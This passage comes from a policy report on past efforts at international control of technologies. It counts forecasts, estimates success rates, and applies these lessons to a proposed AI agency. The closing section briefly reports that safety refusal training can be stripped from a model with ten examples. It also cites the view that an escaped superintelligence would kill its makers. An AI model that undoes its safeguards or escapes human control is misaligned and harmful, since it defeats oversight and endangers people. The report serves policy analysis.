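Russia campaigned for a UN treaty instead. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin negotiations, over American and European opposition. The Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime by consensus in December 2024. More than sixty states, including Russia, China, Britain and many EU members, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign there. The convention needs forty ratifications to enter into force.

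The Western governments that had opposed the talks joined them and narrowed the text of the UN convention, which borrows heavily from the Budapest Convention. Human rights groups and technology companies still object that it obliges governments to help each other collect evidence on any crime that carries at least four years in prison, which in some countries includes criticising the ruler. Neither convention has inspectors, so the Budapest Convention belongs at level 2, as will the UN convention once it is in force. Neither convention controls the technology itself. UN members have agreed only on voluntary norms for cyberattacks by governments, such as not damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime.

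In December 2025 the General Assembly held its twenty-year review of the World Summit's results. It made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, having previously renewed it for five or ten years at a time, and reaffirmed that governments, companies and others should govern the internet together. The UN's role in running the internet is still to host discussions.

### What governments could still take over

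When the working group began meeting in 2004, the internet already had close to a billion users. Private companies owned most of the cables and servers, and engineers agreed technical standards among themselves. A UN council could have gained the legal right to edit the root, but it would have needed the server operators to publish its version and network companies to use it. The 2012 conference had a similar weakness, because most of the traffic belonged to companies in countries that refused to sign.

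In 2005, the United States' refusal was enough to stop the transfer to the United Nations, whatever companies wanted. Private operation of the internet mattered more in 2014, when the United States was ready to give up its role. A working organisation already existed, the people who depended on it wanted to keep it, and the Commerce Department could make their continued control a condition of leaving. Private operation therefore explains who took over the American role better than it explains why the handover took so long.

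Governments also had less need of an international regulator than the arguments for one suggested. China has no say over the root, but it uses companies and networks on its own territory to censor what its citizens can read. The EU likewise regulates privacy through its own law. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts the American, European and Chinese approaches to the internet, and treats cyberspace governance as a warning for AI because disagreement among the major powers left it fragmented.

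ICANN's success is weak evidence that private bodies can govern a dangerous technology. A network that abandoned the shared root of the domain name system would mainly cut its own customers off from everyone else, so companies use it out of self-interest. An AI company that broke an agreed limit on its models, however, might gain an advantage over those that complied.

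## Counting the predictions: how many came true, and how late

Since 1932, politicians, scientists and campaigners have asked for international inspection or ownership of at least eight technologies. Governments created an inspecting or licensing body for three of them: atomic energy, chemical weapons and deep-seabed mining. Each body took more than ten years to create.

The table lists the main statements, with levels from the control scale. It includes proposals as well as forecasts because there are very few sincere forecasts that control would come.

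| Who and when | Kind of statement | Technology | Level predicted or sought | Date implied | Level reached | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French government, 1932 | Proposal | Aircraft | 4 | During the Geneva conference | 0 | Never |
| Aldous Huxley, 1937 | Pessimistic forecast | International air force | 0 | None | 0 | Still true |
| Niels Bohr, 1944 | Forecast, if the Allies made an early offer | Atomic energy | 3 | Before the bomb was finished | 3, for some plants | 1957 |
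| Australia and New Zealand, 1944 | Proposal | Civil aviation | 4 | 1944 | Close to 3 | 1999 |
| Acheson-Lilienthal Report and Baruch, 1946 | Proposal | Atomic energy | 4 | None | 3, for some plants | 1957 |
| *Time*, 1946 | Pessimistic forecast | Atomic energy | No workable plan | 1946 | 1 | 1946 |
| Dwight Eisenhower, 1953 | Proposal | Atomic energy | 4, for donated uranium | None | 3, for some plants | 1957 |
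| Dwight Eisenhower, 1958 | Proposal | Military uses of space | 2 | None | 2, for weapons of mass destruction | 1967 |
| Ireland, 1958 | Proposal | Spread of nuclear weapons | 2 | None | 3 for most states, 2 for the nuclear five | 1970 |
| John F. Kennedy, 1960 | Pessimistic forecast | Spread of nuclear weapons | 10 to 20 countries able to build them | End of 1964 | Five nuclear states | 1964 |
| Malta, 1967 | Proposal | Seabed mining | 4 | None | 4, without the United States | 1994 |
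| British government, 1968 | Proposal | Biological weapons | 2 | None | 2 | 1975 |
| Asilomar scientists, 1975 | Forecast | Genetic engineering | 0, with national codes | Soon | 0, with national codes | 1976 |
| George H. W. Bush, 1984 | Proposal | Chemical weapons | 3 | None | 3 | 1997 |
| Tibor Tóth, 2001 | Proposal | Biological weapons | 3 | 2001 | 2 | Unchanged since 1975 |
| France and Germany, 2001 | Proposal | Human cloning | 2 | None | 1 | 2005 |
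| UN working group, 2005 | Proposal, one of four models | Internet root | Close to 4 | Tunis summit, 2005 | 1 | 2005 |
| McCarthy, 2005 | Forecast | Internet root | 4 | 30 September 2005, later "at least five years" | 1, and a private body from 2016 | 2005 |
| Robert McDowell, 2013 | Fear | Internet | 3 | When the Dubai treaty took effect | 2, with very weak duties | 2015 |
| Independent panel for WHO, 2021 | Proposal | Disease outbreaks | 3 | None | 1 so far | 2025 |

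### A strict count and a lenient one

Three of the rows on atomic energy end in the IAEA, so counting each as a success would count that agency three times. It is safer to count each technology once, starting from the first serious demand for inspectors or international ownership. That gives eight cases: aircraft, civil aviation, atomic energy, seabed mining, chemical weapons, biological weapons, the internet root and disease outbreaks. The count excludes world government because it covers no single technology, and lunar mining because the Moon Agreement put off creating a regime for it.

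The strict count includes a prediction only if control reached the predicted level, on time, and bound the leading states. Most proposals gave no date, so ten years seems a fair limit. None of the eight predictions passes, although the deadline for the one on disease outbreaks is not until 2031. Chemical weapons came closest. The United States and Russia both accepted the inspections that Bush had proposed, but the convention entered into force thirteen years after his proposal. With a fifteen-year limit, one of the eight would pass.

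Under the lenient count, a prediction came true if a binding inspectorate or licensing body was set up at any date. Three of the eight predictions pass. Counting atomic energy among them is generous, because the IAEA's early inspections covered only some plants. Civil aviation fails because states can opt out of the standards that ICAO's auditors check.

Less ambitious demands were met more often. Four rows in the table are demands for a binding ban or limit without inspectors, and three of these led to a treaty, although the space treaty was much narrower than Eisenhower's proposal. Pessimists who forecast that governments would not agree also did well. A forecast of "no inspectorate within ten years" after each first demand would have been right in all seven cases where ten years have passed. Kennedy's pessimistic forecast was wrong, but it was about how many countries would get the bomb.

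### Laplace's rule

The simplest way to turn such a record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success in the next case as

(successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a record with no successes does not produce a probability of zero. For the two counts it gives:

- strict: (0 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2) = 10 per cent, or 11 per cent without the open case of disease outbreaks
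- lenient: (3 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2) = 40 per cent

The lenient figure has no time limit, so it is nearly useless for a forecast with a deadline. No technology had an inspectorate within five years of the first demand, so the five-year estimate is again 1 ÷ 10, or 10 per cent. The twenty-year estimate leaves out the disease case, because that demand is only five years old. Of the other seven, atomic energy (eleven years, counting from 1946) and chemical weapons (thirteen) got inspectorates in time, so the estimate is (2 + 1) ÷ (7 + 2), or 33 per cent. If the inspectors must also be able to inspect the leading states, only chemical weapons count and the estimate falls to 2 ÷ 9, or 22 per cent.

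The 10 per cent figure is probably too high. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule typically overestimates the probability of unprecedented events, because it starts by giving the event a 50 per cent chance on the first try. Few people who know how governments behave would give an international inspectorate a starting chance that high.

### A yearly rate

Another weakness of Laplace's rule is that, when the record is a stretch of time, the result depends on how that time is divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial gets a two in three chance that the next decade will be quiet too. Another seismologist with the same evidence, who treats it as ten yearly trials, gets 11 in 21, or about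 52 per cent.

A yearly rate avoids that choice. It divides the successes by all the years in which somebody was seriously seeking control:

| Technology | Years counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1932 to 1937 | 5 |
| Civil aviation | 1944 | 1 |
| Atomic energy | 1946 to 1957 | 11 |
| Seabed mining | 1967 to 1994 | 27 |
| Chemical weapons | 1984 to 1997 | 13 |
| Biological weapons | 1995 to 2001, 2022 to 2026 | 10 |
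| Internet root | 2003 to 2005 | 2 |
| Disease outbreaks | 2021 to 2025 | 4 |

Three successes in 73 years give a rate *r* of 3 ÷ 73, or 0.041 a year. If the rate stays constant, the chance that nothing happens for *t* years is *e* to the power of minus *rt*, and the chance of at least one success is 1 minus that:

- five years: 1 − e^(−0.041 × 5) = 19 per cent
- twenty years: 1 − e^(−0.041 × 20) = 56 per cent

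These answers depend heavily on the start and end dates chosen. Atomic energy took 26 years if we count from 1944, when Bohr wanted control, to 1970, when the NPT made inspection general. The chemical talks took 29 years if we count from 1968, when diplomats split chemical from biological weapons. One could also count the failed cases up to 2026, on the argument that people never stopped wanting control.

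| Assumption | Successes | Years | Within 5 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient count, as above | 3 | 73 | 19% | 56% |
| Atomic energy from 1944 to 1970, chemical weapons from 1968 | 3 | 104 | 13% | 44% |
| Failed efforts counted up to 2026 | 3 | 286 | 5% | 19% |
| Predicted level, leading states bound, lateness forgiven | 1 | 73 | 7% | 24% |
| Strict count | 0 | 73 | 6% | 22% |

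The last row needs a different formula, because a rate of zero would mean that control can never happen. For a record with no successes, Sevilla and Erdil recommend 1 − (1 + *t*/*T*)^(−1), where *T* is the number of years observed. That gives 5 ÷ 78 and 20 ÷ 93.

The five-year chance is below 20 per cent in every version. The twenty-year chance ranges from 19 to 56 per cent, mostly because the definitions differ.

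Even 19 per cent is too high for a technology whose control people have only just begun to demand. The formula assumes that success is as likely in the second year of talks as in the twentieth, but no success came in the first ten years. The IAEA started work less than four years after Eisenhower proposed it, which shows that governments can move quickly once a leading state wants an agency and asks for little. But they had already been arguing about nuclear control for seven years when he made the proposal.

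The rate also changes from decade to decade. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, nearly 40 per cent of which had no oversight at all. They found 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s (1.7 a year), then none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s (0.1 a year over the two decades). These totals include treaties in which two rivals inspect each other, so they cannot go straight into the formula, but a forecaster who used the 1990s as a guide would have greatly overestimated the number of agreements in the next twenty years.

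### How the count can mislead

Eight cases are very few. If the true success rate were the same for every technology, a record of three in eight would be compatible with anything from about 14 to 70 per cent. (This is the 95 per cent range that goes with Laplace's rule.)

The cases are also less independent than this calculation assumes. Washington and Moscow decided most of them, and the biological talks of the 1990s began partly because the chemical ones had succeeded. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification since the Second World War and only two major ones in other fields, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Counting agreements would therefore mostly measure how those two governments handled nuclear weapons. Counting proposals would have a similar effect,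 because the IAEA would supply three of the five successes. Setting aside McCarthy's forecast and McDowell's fear, ten rows in the table of statements propose or forecast control at level 3 or 4, and five of them are marked as lenient successes. Laplace's rule would then give 6 ÷ 12, or 50 per cent.

Historians remember the Baruch Plan but have forgotten many smaller schemes that failed, and a good denominator would include those too. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* has a dataset of all the arms control agreements proposed since 1945, including those that never entered into force. For weapons, this is a better starting point than a list of treaties. Most weapons never get as far as a proposal. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call arms control "exceedingly rare historically", so the chance that a weapon picked at random comes under international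 control would be well below the rates here.

Other choices would move the lenient figure of 40 per cent as follows:

- Treating warnings as predictions adds failures. Four more, such as Einstein's and Russell's calls for world government, would make it 4 ÷ 14, or 29 per cent.
- Governments created the IAEA after giving up on the plan of 1946, so its creation does not fulfil that plan. Without it, the figure is 3 ÷ 10, or 30 per cent.
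- An address list and a ban on unlicensed mining are doubtful comparisons for a dangerous technology. With only aircraft, atomic energy, chemical weapons and biological weapons, the figure is 3 ÷ 6, or 50 per cent.
- The control scale does not count inspections that two rivals carry out on each other. If it did, long-range missiles would become a ninth case and a fourth success, and the figure would be 5 ÷ 11, or 45 per cent.

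The dispute over the IAEA matters most because it affects what counts as a successful forecast. If a proposal for strict control leads to a much weaker agency a decade later, its supporters will be tempted to say they were right, but anyone who had relied on strict control would have been badly misled.

### How long treaties take

Lateness can also be measured by the years from first proposal to entry into force. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts and concluded that the gestation of an arms control treaty is "often not years, but decades". Governments interested in a chemical weapons ban had worked on its verification for 30 years before the treaty. Bennett chose the ten treaties in the study partly for their success, so failed efforts probably took longer or never ended.

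| Treaty | First proposed | Adopted | In force | Years from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 1958 | 1967 | 1967 | 9 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1968 | 1970 | 12 |
| Law of the Sea Convention (seabed rules) | 1967 | 1982 | 1994 | 27 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1972 | 1975 | 7 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1984 | 1992 | 1997 | 13 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | About 2000 | 2013 | 2014 | 14 |
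| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2007 | 2008 | 2010 | 3 |

The median wait is twelve years. (The starting date for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapon sales, comes from testimony on openparliament.ca, a site that publishes Canadian parliamentary records.) Governments negotiated the gas and nuclear treaties after they had seen the weapons used, and measuring from first use makes the wait longer. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that armies first used gas on a large scale in 1915, ten years before the ban on its use and 78 years before governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. For nuclear weapons, the wait was 23 years, from 1945 to the NPT.

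Most of the delay comes before a treaty's text exists. For the eleven arms control treaties since 1963 for which Bennett lists both dates, the median gap between adoption and entry into force was about 21 months. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, however, was adopted in 1996 and is still not in force. START II, the intended successor to the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, never took effect, according to *Governing dual-use technologies*.

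A treaty can also be in force when many of the states that signed it have not ratified it. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, found that about a quarter of the signatories of the Outer Space Treaty and the Arms Trade Treaty had not ratified. They found no significant relationship between such gaps and intrusive verification, dispute procedures or the number of parties. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps. Onderco and Vignoli (2025), in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, studied ratifications from 1976 to 2020 and found that states joined more slowly when a treaty imposed stronger obligations or when they had a rival. They joined faster when the treaty was precise and delegated more to outside bodies. These findings suggest that an inspectorate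 need not slow ratification. But both studies cover only treaties that governments agreed on, and demands for inspectors may have prevented agreement on others.

Trade agreements are much quicker to negotiate. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, put the average at 28 months for 88 regional deals. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that agreements with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, found that, across 168 agreements, security talks ran longer and talks on other subjects ran shorter when an international organisation made the first proposal.

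The cluster munitions treaty was the fastest in the table because its supporters left the UN forum where any state could block them. They set a two-year deadline and allowed decisions by vote, as Wan and colleagues describe. The United States, Russia and China did not sign, and the treaty has no inspectors.

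## Why most of the predictions failed

Supporters of the cluster munitions ban could go ahead without the countries that refused to join, but control of bombers or the atomic bomb meant little unless it bound the leading states. Scholars have several explanations for why those states usually refused, and each fits some of the cases well and at least one badly.

### Inspections that reveal too much

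Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals rarely agree to limit arms, since arms races are expensive and both sides should gain from keeping the same balance of power at lower cost. Fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a government could let in enough inspectors to prove that it is complying. But inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also learn how to attack the country.

A deal therefore has to meet two conditions. In a simplified version of their model, *p* is the chance that inspectors catch a violation:

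- Detection: *p* × *L* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *G*, where *G* is what a cheat gains if nobody notices and *L* is what it loses if caught.
- Security: *E* ≤ *D*, where *E* is what the inspecting state could gain by exploiting what it learns, and *D* is what the deal is worth to it. *E* rises with *p*.

Suppose *G* is 30 and *L* is 10, so inspectors must have at least a 75 per cent chance of catching a violation (30 ÷ 40). Suppose also that *E* is 20 × *p* and *D* is 12. Inspections that catch more than 60 per cent of violations would then reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the deal. No level of inspection meets both conditions, so the two governments keep arming although both would prefer an agreement.

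Changing the numbers can make the deal work. If the limit is a hundred warheads instead of none, a few hidden ones matter less. With *G* at 10, the deal works if inspectors have a 50 to 60 per cent chance of catching a violation. It also works if a device halves what inspectors learn about other weapons, because *E* then never reaches 12. And if spies and satellites can catch 75 per cent of violations by themselves, no country has to admit inspectors.

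Coe and Vaynman find historical examples of each. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and the British Admiralty feared they would discover how low its stocks had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles after the Americans gave up their demand for inspections "anytime anywhere", which would also have let Soviet inspectors into American weapons plants. The Americans instead proposed inspecting a single missile factory, with a sensor that identified the banned missile without revealing the design of others.

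Iraq fits the argument best. It had suspended its work on banned weapons by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors' visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

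The Biological Weapons Convention is evidence against the theory that governments agree to control a weapon only when they can detect cheating. Governments signed that ban in 1972 although nobody could check compliance. The Soviet Union then cheated, as one would expect under the theory. The internet root is outside the theory, which is about weapons, but it shows that a government can refuse international control even when inspection is not an issue.

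### Technologies that look alike in peace and war

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), ask which technologies make these two conditions hard to meet. Where military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to see more before they can be sure. Where a technology is in use all over an army or an economy, each visit exposes more. Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 weapons technologies on both points, dividing some into periods, which gave 29 cases. Their scores for the technologies that matter most here are:

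| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widespread is it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space, to 1970 | Yes | Narrow | Ban on nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Nuclear | No | Narrow | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical | No | Narrow in armies, wide in industry | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biological, since 1953 | No | Narrow in armies, wide in industry | Treaty without inspections |
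| Fixed-wing aircraft | Yes | Wide | Limits checked from a distance or by restricted inspections |
| Space, since 1970 | No | Wide | Talks but no agreement |
| Cyber weapons | No | Wide | No agreement |

They call the combination in the last two rows a "dead zone". American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that attack satellites. The Soviet side wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which could approach a satellite to repair or wreck it. Neither government could show that its spacecraft were harmless without exposing secrets.

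Nuclear technology was easier to bring under international control because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's military and economy. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they saw no danger to other parts of their defences and thought inspections would reassure Moscow.

The theory is more convincing than some of its scores. Chemical and biological technology have identical scores, yet Vaynman and Volpe expect inspections for chemical technology and put biological technology in the dead zone. The difference must come from something they did not score, such as the fact that a few kilograms of germs can do as much harm as tonnes of gas. They also score military and civil aircraft as easy to tell apart from 1903 onwards, whereas Coe and Vaynman quote British and American officials of the 1920s who thought that any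 country could turn civil aviation to military use. The officials' opinion matters more for the interwar talks. It would move aircraft into the dead zone, which fits the complete failure of the interwar plan.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too, and suggest that governments try to regulate how states use such technologies instead of which ones they possess.

### Why a long future makes bargaining harder

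Many political scientists have argued that governments cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other's cheating later. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, agrees that this helps enforce an agreement, but argues that governments first have to choose among many possible agreements. If the one they choose will last for decades, even a small advantage in it is worth a lot, so each government has more reason to hold out for better terms.

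In his model two states face two possible deals, each of which suits one of them better. Both bear the cost of having no agreement until one gives way. If neither does so at once, the average wait is

(*x* − *y*) ÷ (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

where *x* − *y* is the gap between the better and the worse deal, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what each state loses every year without an agreement, and *r* is the rate at which leaders discount the future. In Fearon's example the gap is 1, each state loses 5 a year, and *r* is 10 per cent. The average wait is then one year, and the chance of agreement within a year is 63 per cent.

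The next table uses a lower discount rate, meaning that leaders care more about the future. Its second column uses Fearon's condition for enforcement and assumes that a side that cheats gains 50 a year until the other side notices.

| Discount rate | Longest time a violation can go unnoticed before cheating pays | Average wait for agreement | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 months | 1 year | 63% |
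| 5% | 23 months | 2 years | 39% |
| 2% | 57 months | 5 years | 18% |

Patient governments can accept slower detection, but they take longer to agree. The American and Soviet delegations of 1946 to 1949 behaved much like the two states in Fearon's model, each waiting for the other to move first. The finding that trade agreements with no end date take twice as long to negotiate also supports the model.

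The Chicago conference of 1944 fits Fearon's model less easily, because it produced a permanent convention on civil aviation in under six weeks. Fearon could answer that the state with the least to lose from no agreement usually gets its way, and that the United States was in that position because it had most of the world's long-range transport aircraft. But his model allows both a quick agreement and a long stalemate, so almost any outcome can be made to fit it.

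Fearon also warns that the record of serious negotiations makes verification look like a smaller obstacle than it is, because governments rarely bargain seriously over rules they could not enforce. They avoid the subject or sign something vague instead.

### Leading states and their rivals

A government that expects to stay ahead in a technology has the most to lose from rules that treat every country alike. American attitudes in 1946 are the clearest example. The American decision to give up biological weapons in 1969 is evidence against this explanation, because the United States had a strong programme and asked for nothing in return.

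Governments that lead in a technology also use agreements to stay ahead. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) separates three aims of arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage) and describes how President Nixon's administration combined them in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the two superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, and the NPT suited both of them for that reason. A government with a lead therefore resists rules that would end it, but may support rules that hold others back.

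Coe and Vaynman doubt that a desire for superiority can block an agreement by itself, since a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply. Their argument holds where the two sides can agree on unequal numbers of weapons. The unequal deal offered in 1946 would have left the Soviet Union with no bombs while the United States kept its own for an unstated period.

The other main reason was that a rival was determined to catch up, and Stalin's bomb programme is the best example. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues more generally that states with hostile aims will not limit the capabilities they most need (NIPP, 2026). It builds on the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in a 1992 book that arms control must fail. The rule is hard to test, because whenever a hostile state does give up a weapon, one can say that it never really needed it.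 The Soviet Union also fits the rule poorly. In 1972, 23 years after its first bomb test, it accepted limits on its long-range missiles, and in 1987 it agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles under inspection. Once the Soviet Union had caught up, its leaders could agree to limits that they had refused while they were behind.

### Owners and beneficiaries

Private ownership explains only some of the failures. It is consistent with the failure of the biological weapons talks in 2001, when American drug companies opposed routine visits by inspectors. But chemical companies supported the convention that opened their plants to inspectors, after pressing for rules that protected their trade secrets. And the atomic plan of 1946 failed although governments owned nearly everything it covered. Whether the owners expect to gain matters more, and chemical companies stood to lose trade if their countries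 stayed out of the convention.

Disputes over who benefits have held up the Pandemic Agreement, under which African countries want vaccines in return for pathogen samples. Such disputes also made the Moon Agreement unattractive to every country that could reach the Moon. The NPT is a counterexample, since 191 parties have joined it even though it is openly unequal. Fearon's model offers a reason. A state with a bad deal is tempted to break it, but less so if having no deal would hurt it more, and most countries would be worse off if their neighbours were free to build bombs. The model also suggests that the treaty will come under strain as some of those countries grow stronger. Talks can fail even when there are no benefits to divide, as the talks on human cloning did because governments disagreed about the moral status of an embryo.

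### Disasters and parliaments

People who predict international control often expect a disaster to bring it about. The gassing of Halabja in 1988 and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 did help to produce the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Additional Protocol, but in both cases negotiators or inspectors could build on years of earlier work. Governments agreed to talks within months of Hiroshima, but they took more than five years after Covid-19 emerged to adopt a pandemic agreement, which doesn't provide for inspectors.

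The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the hardest case for this explanation. It badly frightened both superpowers, but their 1964 talks on freezing missile forces still failed. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the Soviet Union launched satellites and missiles with the same rockets from the same sites, so the Americans wanted inspections that Moscow would not accept. By the early 1970s, they note, missiles sat in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets. Coe and Vaynman instead credit better satellite photography with making limits possible. Neither change was a disaster, and because both happened in the same few years, it is difficult to say which mattered more.

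A leader who agrees to international control may also fail to get it through the legislature. The United States signed the 1994 agreement on seabed mining but has never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the agreement modifies. But the Senate approved both the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and most of the failed plans collapsed long before any legislature could vote on them.

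Graham, who analysed more than 500 opinion surveys and four arms control efforts, thinks that voters influence every stage, not only ratification. By his reckoning, support below 50 per cent rarely affects policy, 60 to 69 per cent can overcome powerful officials, and 70 to 79 per cent makes politicians act and deters opponents. His own figures for 1946 are hard to fit to this scale, because more than 70 per cent of Americans wanted a world law against making atomic bombs and about as many wanted to keep the secret of the bomb. Both groups were large enough to get their way, but their aims were incompatible. Graham adds that the result also depends on which political faction understands public opinion better and explains itself in the public's terms, and in 1946 that was the opponents of sharing.

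### Whether treaties work once they exist

The forecasters expected control to make people safer, which requires more than a signed agreement. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) did the first systematic review of whether treaties achieve their aims. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that they searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations. They then pooled the results of the 82 better studies.

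*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* found that agreements on trade and finance consistently did what governments wanted, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that enforcement mechanisms could make these other treaties more effective. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a protocol for a similar review, gives legal penalties, fines and "naming and shaming" as examples of enforcement mechanisms.

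Inspection alone does not enforce an agreement. The IAEA can report a violation but cannot punish it. Aviation safety comes closer to enforcement, because governments can keep a badly supervised airline out of their airports.

There are two reasons for caution about applying the study to arms control. First, statisticians measure a treaty's effect most easily by comparing members with similar non-members, which is hard when nearly every country has joined. But it is clear without such a comparison that the declared stocks of chemical weapons are gone. Second, enforcement may help less than it appears to. Fearon cites work by George Downs and colleagues, who argue that governments go only as far in an agreement as they expect to be able to enforce. Treaties with penalties may therefore do better partly because the governments that accept penalties already meant to comply.

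### What the partial successes had in common

The agreements that reached level 3 or 4, together with the narrower ones that lasted, shared most of these conditions:

- **The leading states gave up little that they still wanted.** They kept their nuclear arsenals under the NPT, they had stopped relying on gas by 1990, and neither superpower planned to station bombs in orbit. When governments agreed on the seabed rules, nobody was mining there.
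- **The strongest rivals both wanted the agreement.** Washington and Moscow wrote most of the NPT and accepted chemical inspections for themselves. The seabed rules came into force without the United States, which is now preparing to license mining on its own.
- **Inspectors had something specific to look for.** They can weigh plutonium, and they can compare a chemical plant with its declaration.
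- **Staying out was costly.** Outsiders risked losing reactors and fuel, trade in listed chemicals, or a secure legal title to minerals.
- **The companies concerned went along with it.** Chemical firms hosted trial inspections, and the telephone monopolies owned shares in Intelsat.

The first two conditions seem close to necessary for control that binds the leading states. The atomic plan of 1946 met the third, because uranium was well suited to inspection, but not the first two. The plans for aircraft in 1932 met none of the five. The other three conditions affected how strict an agreement became and how long it took. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention, which met all five by the 1990s, took thirteen years from the first American draft.

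### Small numbers and hindsight

Eight cases are too few to show which of these causes matters. Suppose a historian tests twenty possible causes that have nothing to do with the result, each with an even chance of being present in any case. The chance that at least one matches all eight outcomes is about 7 per cent. If the historian allows one exception, it rises to 51 per cent. Every explanation above has at least one exception, so a fair amount of the apparent fit could be luck.

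The scholars' own results also deserve some suspicion. Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of their 29 cases strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it. But they scored the technologies knowing how each case had turned out. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they chose those three settings, and more than half of the spending occurred elsewhere.

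The first condition on the list is especially open to hindsight, because once a state has given up a weapon, it is easy to decide that the state did not want it. What officials wrote beforehand is better evidence. Nixon's advisers called germ weapons unreliable before he renounced them, and American planners wrote in 1946 that they needed the bomb to make up for a shrinking army. Both records support the condition.

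A better test is to apply the conditions to ongoing talks. The conditions imply that governments will not accept routine inspections for biological weapons in the next few years, whatever the working group agrees this December, because inspectors still have nothing as distinctive as plutonium to look for. They also imply that the Pandemic Agreement's annex will work only if companies and countries that stay out find it harder to get samples and genetic data.

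## Which past arrangement could serve as a model for an AI agency

People who want an AI agency have borrowed from almost every arrangement in this history, but most often from those for atomic energy. How much they can borrow from each one depends on how closely AI resembles the technology it was meant to control.

### How AI differs from nuclear technology

Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that private companies lead AI development, that verification is difficult, and that AI is useful across the whole economy. Zaidi and Dafoe stressed the first two points. Some of the critics Hatz reviews add that experts disagree about AI's dangers and that nobody knows how fast it will develop.

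The breadth of AI's uses is the biggest obstacle to controlling it. The consultants of 1946 could divide atomic work into safe and dangerous activities, but the same training makes an AI model both more useful and more dangerous, as Scher (2025) points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. AI's closest equivalent to denatured uranium is a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, but this training is easy to undo. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers removed it with ten training examples, for less than $0.20.

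Models are also easy to copy, unlike plutonium. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), inspectors can no longer control who has it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that nobody could stop people from using the powerful models already published.

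AI is easier to control in one respect, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use product that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, but only one to three for many steps in making AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them.

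Scher names another difference that could help. A bomb gives its owner an advantage, but a superintelligence that escaped control would kill its makers along with everyone else. If leaders believed this, they would lose nothing they wanted by giving up superintelligence, which would meet the first condition that the past successes shared. But most leaders still treat AI as a source of wealth and power.

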